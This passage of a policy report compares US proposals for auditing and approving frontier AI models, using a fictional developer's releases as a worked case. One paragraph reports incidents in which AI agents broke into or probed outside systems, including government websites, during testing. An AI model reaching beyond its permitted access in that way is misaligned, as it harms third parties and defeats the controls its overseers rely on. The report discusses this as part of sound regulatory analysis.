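Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. A regulator that copied only the random assignment, or only the repeat visits, couldn't assume it would get the same results.

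An AI audit is also harder to check than a pollution reading. A second technician can sample the same chimney again and expect a similar result, but two expert teams can each spend a month attacking the same model and reach different conclusions because one team thought of a better method.

### Which remedies would work for AI

The table shows which faults in the evidence each remedy could expose.

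| Remedy | Invented results | Selected results | Overly generous judgement | A danger nobody thought to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors assigned and paid by the regulator | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Unannounced and changing tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Access to internal records | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Liability for false statements | Yes, with proof | Only if the law requires all results | Rarely | No |
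| Approvals that expire | No | No | No | Yes, once somebody discovers it |

Assigning auditors has the best evidence behind it and would be fairly cheap to try. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose the auditor and set the fee. With 25 launches a year, repeating a fifth of the audits would mean five extra evaluations. Assigning auditors matters more in AI than in Gujarat because AI auditors have so few potential customers. An auditor that upset one of five frontier developers could lose a fifth of its business. Independent verification organizations would have the same conflict of interest if developers could choose among them.

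The main obstacle is a shortage of independent auditors. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if everyone on the list has the same conflict of interest, so the regulator would need some testers of its own.

Unannounced tests are easiest after release, when the regulator can use a hosted model as any customer would. Before release, the developer has to provide access, so it will know a test is coming, but it doesn't need to know the questions. If all the questions change each time, nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects a safer model or an easier test. Reusing some secret questions in every test would solve this until those questions leaked.

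Internal records can expose selective reporting. A developer could register its safety tests before running them and then submit every result, including failed and abandoned runs. An auditor could compare the submitted runs with the company's computing logs, much as an EU certifier compares implants with silicone purchases. The auditor could also compare what the developer tells the regulator with what it tells customers, since the banks' interest rates reflected risks that the official estimates understated. If Tern told the regulator that Heron 4 was poor at finding software flaws while its sales staff told customers the opposite, the auditor should ask why.

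The main drawbacks of outside audits are that developers would have to show auditors valuable information and that a thief could target the auditor instead of the developer. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving with only their findings.

Liability has been weaker in practice than it sounds. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ended a legal exemption for rating agencies, so an issuer that included a rating in its registration documents needed the agency's consent to be named as an expert. Consenting would have exposed the agencies to lawsuits, and they refused. SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose certain ratings, so public sales of these securities could have stopped. To prevent this, SEC staff let issuers leave the ratings out. In *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), the SEC extended that waiver with no end date. More than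 eleven years later, Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to reverse it.

AI auditors could refuse in the same way if a new law made them fully liable for any danger they missed. They would find it easier to accept and insure a narrower duty that covered false statements and tests they claimed to have run but didn't.

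PIP's victims also found that suing a certifier is slow. A French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay substantial compensation in November 2013 (CMS, *French PIP/TÜV decision*), but related litigation continued for years. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced inspections (Mezher 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). Liability therefore works better if the law first states what the auditor must do.

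SB 53 already prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption is fair to a developer that makes an honest mistake. It would also protect most favourable judgement calls of the kind Behn and colleagues found in banks. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the rule covers.

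Good evidence can also become outdated, and an expiry date deals with that problem. If approval lasted six months, Tern would have to show that Heron 4 still passed after researchers had discovered new attacks. The regulator could require only the tests that had changed, since repeating all of them could create a backlog like the one in Europe's device system. The regulator should also be able to end an approval early after a serious incident. Expiry, like withdrawal, works only if Tern has not published the model's weights.

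## Which structure do the main proposals choose, and how would each handle frequent releases?

The main US proposals differ on who should have to act on evidence about a model, and on whether they should act before or after its release. Only one, from the think tank Third Way, would clearly require a decision on every new frontier model before the public gets it, though supporters of these proposals often compare them to aircraft or drug approval.

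### Proposals that start from the model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models with airplanes. He proposes that a qualified third party test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

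His best argument is that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities have made the risks definite enough to test for. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so he then favoured laws that only required developers to publish information.

The company's Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay, is less strict than the aviation rules in the analogy. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Under the framework, a developer would test its own model, publish a system card and release the model without needing outside approval. An independent evaluator would regularly review the developer's latest risk report.

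Anthropic offers the power to block a model as a set of options for lawmakers. In the main one, a government agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

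The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court for any of these measures and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Those limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike.

The agency might act too late, since a developer could publish a model's weights on the same day as its system card. Anthropic responds that governments could begin with a light version and strengthen it as models improve, which works for hosted models but not for published weights.

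Aviation also shows how updates can be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under an amended version of a certificate from 1967. Two crashes killed 346 people. A new flight-control system that regulators had not fully understood contributed to both. An AI law modelled on aviation would therefore need a good rule for deciding which changes reopen an approval. The framework's rule for system cards requires a new one only if a model is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything the developer has deployed before, or if its safeguards are materially weaker than those of a comparable or stronger model.

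Sexton's plan for Third Way goes further. Either CAISI or a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would decide before each launch whether the model is safe to release. A model that failed could not be released, but any block would have a time limit.

His best argument is that the government should treat companies equally. He considers GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5, yet the government pulled only Fable 5 and never explained what had changed when it let the model return. A written process would give companies rules they could hold officials to.

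The strongest objection is that a future White House could use the same process against companies it disliked. Sexton raises this objection and replies that the White House already has a veto in practice. Giving the decision to IVOs might make it somewhat less political, but developers would pay the IVOs. Sexton also leaves open which updates would count as a new model, which would largely determine the reviewers' workload.

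Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, including code, training data and model weights. Developers that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

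This resembles a licence, except that the condition for release is cooperation, so a developer that handed over everything could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would also have to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight, so the bill is mainly a way to gather evidence before Congress chooses a structure. Its advantage is that officials would examine the model itself instead of the developer's account of it.

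The main objections are that officials could delay a release by repeatedly requesting more material, and that a government store of model weights would attract thieves. Congress could reduce both problems by setting a deadline for requests and having officials test on the developer's own servers.

### What drug approval can and can't offer

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a broader case for approval in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Because the FDA controls entry to the market, drug companies run trials they would otherwise have little reason to pay for. Others can then use the results, as European doctors did with the American stent trials.

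A duty to publish test results is weaker, because a developer can avoid an embarrassing result by not running the test. Companies also shape the evidence they produce for a regulator, as German banks did with their risk models, but this is a reason for the regulator to choose the tests. It can do so more easily when the developer needs its permission.

Carpenter and Ezell, whose definition of approval regulation appeared in Section 1, are more doubtful about applying it to frontier AI. They identify four places where the fit is poor:

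- **The product is hard to define.** Unlike a drug, a model changes with its training, tools and safeguards.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** Nobody can give good odds for some of them, or even list them all.
- **Risks can spread.** A danger in one model may carry over to other systems and to people who never used it.
- **Many companies are involved.** One may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may sell it to hospitals.

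They recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests, which could make approval workable later.

The most useful part of drug regulation to keep is probably the link between a required test and a decision. A regulator could base its decision on a narrow question, such as whether a model gives a beginner much more help with a dangerous virus than the last model the regulator reviewed. That is easier to judge than whether a general-purpose model is "safe", and the approval could specify the safeguards and tools that the regulator had tested. This would not help much with companies that build on the model, because they may change all of those safeguards and tools.

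### Duties that follow the developer

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) regulates the company more than the model. It adds duties as the developer's size increases, using the thresholds in Section 8.

| Developer | At a release | The rest of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publishes a report on a new or substantially modified model by the time it is deployed | Reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
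| Large | The same | Also registers, publishes and follows a safety framework, hires an independent auditor every year, and reports on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | The same | Also hires an IVO, which reports at least every six months |

An official in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. The state laws have no such requirements. The annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

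"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model that was very useful for medical research could be approved with a higher risk of a pandemic than a less useful one. A private firm would make the first judgement about how to weigh benefits against risk.

The best argument for this structure is that some dangers arise before a model's release. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems during testing. A Claude model got into real third-party systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed systems that included US and Australian government websites. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent these incidents. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and one congressman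 wanted to add containment wording after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Sexton's objection is that the bill never makes anybody decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. An earlier draft by two of the bill's backers drew a similar complaint. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The bill's answer is a power to issue emergency orders:

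1. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can suspend or restrict it for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
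3. After making a written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if a new finding supports that.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court.

The risk must be imminent, meaning present or impending, and must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Test results suggesting that a model might help a skilled group build a weapon next year may not be imminent enough to qualify.

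Courts could not review a mistaken order during the first 45 days, except on constitutional claims. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days, about three-quarters of a six-month product life.

The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out another shutdown under export law like Fable 5's, but officials could still give a different reason, such as access by foreign nationals. The bill's wording would also be a problem for Anthropic's defence that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, because the bill excludes risks from information people can already get elsewhere only if the source isn't another foundation model.

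The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the department took the full 180 days, those developers might not start working with an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. Rep. Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the bill targets. Since the bill doesn't delay this part, the state duties could disappear up to a year before developers had to publish federal frameworks. Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework.

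Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June, sets out a similar plan. The government would license private auditors to check whether the leading developers followed their own safety frameworks and how they used AI to build better AI. Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and co-wrote the spending threshold in Section 8, was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the piece.

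Ball argues that private auditors could pay experts more than the government can, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad. A certificate could be compulsory, or it could bring rewards such as government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. Large customers and insurers would probably avoid a developer that had lost even a voluntary certificate.

He also thinks developers learn how to improve safeguards mainly by watching people use released models. Holding back every model would delay that learning and shorten the few months in which a developer earns back much of a model's cost.

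An auditor who checks a company against its own rules can't do much if the rules are weak. Ball accepts that this criticism is fair, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the developers are best placed to start, and that auditors working inside several companies would soon learn which practices were best. This is plausible, but close contact doesn't always raise standards, as the rating agencies showed in their work with the banks that designed CDOs.

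### The case against prior approval

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, opposes any mandatory approval. His best argument is that it would delay American models while attackers turned to foreign open ones. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have also opposed AI licensing, mainly because it favours large companies that can afford to comply. Without an approval step, frequent releases don't create a queue, and small developers don't need a compliance department.

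Sexton's strongest reply is that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. Castro supports a larger CAISI budget, which would improve its tests but would not require anyone to submit a model. No big developer is known to have refused, but one that found a serious danger shortly before a profitable launch would be the most tempted to.

In June, the government restricted two companies' models although Congress had passed no licensing law. Ball compares this with the crypto industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules to unpredictable enforcement. Opponents of licensing therefore also need a way to limit the government's informal power, and the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is the most developed attempt so far.

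### Where the bills stand after the election

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Its original cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

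The Senate did no better. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes other negotiators' work on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those bipartisan efforts were in trouble by the end of the month. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

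Democrats then won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, but say it is unclear what shape any AI legislation will take. Party leaders had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A law that requires approval would therefore need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

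States may act before the federal government. In September, California set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, though the FRONTIER Act could partly override them.

### Six months at Tern Labs

Suppose the fictional Tern Labs, now large enough for every tier of the FRONTIER Act, makes four releases in six months:

- **January:** Heron 4, a major model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is much better than Heron 3 at finding software flaws
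- **March:** Heron 4.1, the same model after a little more training in coding
- **April:** Heron 4.2, which adds a web browser
- **June:** Heron 4 Mini, a cheap model that Tern trained from scratch on Heron 4's answers, using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Proposal | Heron 4 | Heron 4.1 and 4.2 | Heron 4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests and a system card | A card only if risky abilities grow materially or safeguards weaken | A card only if its safeguards are materially weaker than Heron 4's |
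| Sexton | A decision by CAISI or an IVO before launch | Continued evaluation; a new decision only if they count as new models | A decision only if the definition of "frontier" covers it |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Government testing, with materials on request | The same, if the department asks | Nothing, because it is below the threshold |
| FRONTIER Act | A public report by launch | A report on 4.2 if the browser calls for a new risk assessment; 4.1 is unclear | Nothing, because it is below the threshold |
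| Ball | Whatever Tern's framework requires, with an auditor checking | The same | The same |
| Castro and Cato | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The uncertainty about Heron 4.1 comes from the FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. More training doesn't clearly fit that definition, although another part of the bill seems to treat it as a substantial modification. The Commerce Department would therefore decide in its rules whether the most common kind of update needs a report.

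Whether the Mini needs a report also depends on how Tern made it. If Tern had cut down Heron 4 to make it, Heron 4's training compute would probably count and the Mini would need a report. Training a separate small model on Heron 4's answers avoids that, even if both methods would give the Mini much the same abilities.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | What could go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A series of small gains, until the next six-monthly risk report |
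| Sexton | CAISI or an IVO | Big changes that Tern calls updates |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | The Energy Department, but only if Tern fails to cooperate | The Mini, and later versions that the department doesn't ask about |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The Mini, and perhaps Heron 4.1 |
| Ball | Nobody directly, unless certificates are compulsory | Dangers that Tern's framework leaves out |
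| Castro and Cato | Tern, or a court after harm has occurred | Anything Tern doesn't submit for testing |

Suppose that in July somebody finds a way to make Heron 4 attack hospital networks. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. An order against Heron 4 would also cover Heron 4.1, because the bill extends orders to models that developers make by modifying the original.

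The Mini could stay on sale. An order covers models trained on the original's answers only if the developer makes those models after receiving the order, and Tern released the Mini in June. The Secretary might not be able to issue a separate order for the Mini either, since that power covers only models above the compute threshold. Congress could fix this by applying orders to every model derived from the suspended one, whatever its date or size.

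If the danger was serious but not imminent, the IVO would have seven days to report that its earlier assessment no longer held, and Tern would then have up to 21 days to tell the government what it planned to do. All four models could remain available throughout.

Ball's auditors might notice the problem sooner if they worked inside Tern every day, but they could only threaten to withdraw a certificate. Sexton's reviewers would have examined Heron 4 most closely in January, when nobody knew about this attack, so his plan would still rely on continued evaluation and the power to reverse the approval.

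### Full review first, class approval afterwards

A mixed design would use full review when a model does something new, and let later models through if they stay within limits set by that review. It could work like this:

1. The regulator supervises the biggest spenders on AI research and can bring in a smaller developer's model if it is as capable as one already under review.
2. It publishes a list of dangerous abilities and a threshold for each. The first model to cross a threshold gets a full review, as does any model with a dangerous ability that the list doesn't mention.
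3. An approval sets limits on test scores, safeguards, tools, computing effort per answer and who may have access. Publishing the weights always requires a separate decision.
4. A later model from the same developer can go out a few days after the developer files a notice and test results, provided it stays within those limits and the regulator doesn't object. The comparison is always with the last fully reviewed model.
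5. After the regulator has reviewed several models with the same ability, it publishes criteria that any developer can use.
6. Approvals expire after a set time, and the regulator fully tests a random sample of the models that came through on notices.

The fifth step follows the order in which the SEC handled ordinary exchange-traded funds. The table applies the design to Tern, using invented waiting times.

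| Release | Treatment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 4 | Full review, with early access for hospitals, banks and software companies | 30 days |
| Heron 4.1 | Notice: its cyber score is 4 points above Heron 4's, and the limit is 10 | 5 days |
| Heron 4.2 | Review of the browser's effect on cyber risk only | 10 days |
| Heron 4 Mini | Notice: lower scores and the same safeguards | 5 days |

Tern would wait 50 days in total, compared with 120 if all four releases had a 30-day review. The regulator would save even more. If five developers followed this pattern twice a year, they would make 40 releases, but the team in Section 6 could finish only 24 full reviews a year.

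Under the mixed design, those 40 releases would need 10 full reviews, 10 narrow ones and 20 notices. If a narrow review takes a third as much work as a full one and a notice takes a twentieth, the total workload equals about 14 full reviews. Fully testing one in five of the releases that need only a notice would raise it to about 18, which would fill three-quarters of the team's time and leave some time for unexpected work.

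The hardest part is deciding what counts as new, as the SEC found with "novel" funds. Published thresholds would settle most cases, but the listed tests might miss an unexpected ability. The regulator would need the power to remove a model from the fast route, and it should have to give written reasons when it does.

The design also penalizes the first developer to reach a new ability. Tern would wait 30 days with Heron 4, while a rival with a similar model might later use the published criteria and wait five. In 2017, Ariel Stern found a similar pattern in medical devices. The first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA spent about 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than later entrants. To avoid the longer wait, a developer might hide a new ability so that its model passes as an ordinary update.

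Some people would welcome a small penalty for being first because it would weaken the incentive to race. But it could also give developers another reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their own models. The regulator could offset this by being more lenient with developers that report new abilities themselves.

Congress could add much of this to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed evaluators, incident reports and emergency orders. The main addition would require the Commerce Department to decide, by a deadline, whether a model with a new dangerous ability may be released. The bill would also need to cover models by capability as well as compute, so that developers of future models like Heron 4 Mini would at least have to file a notice.
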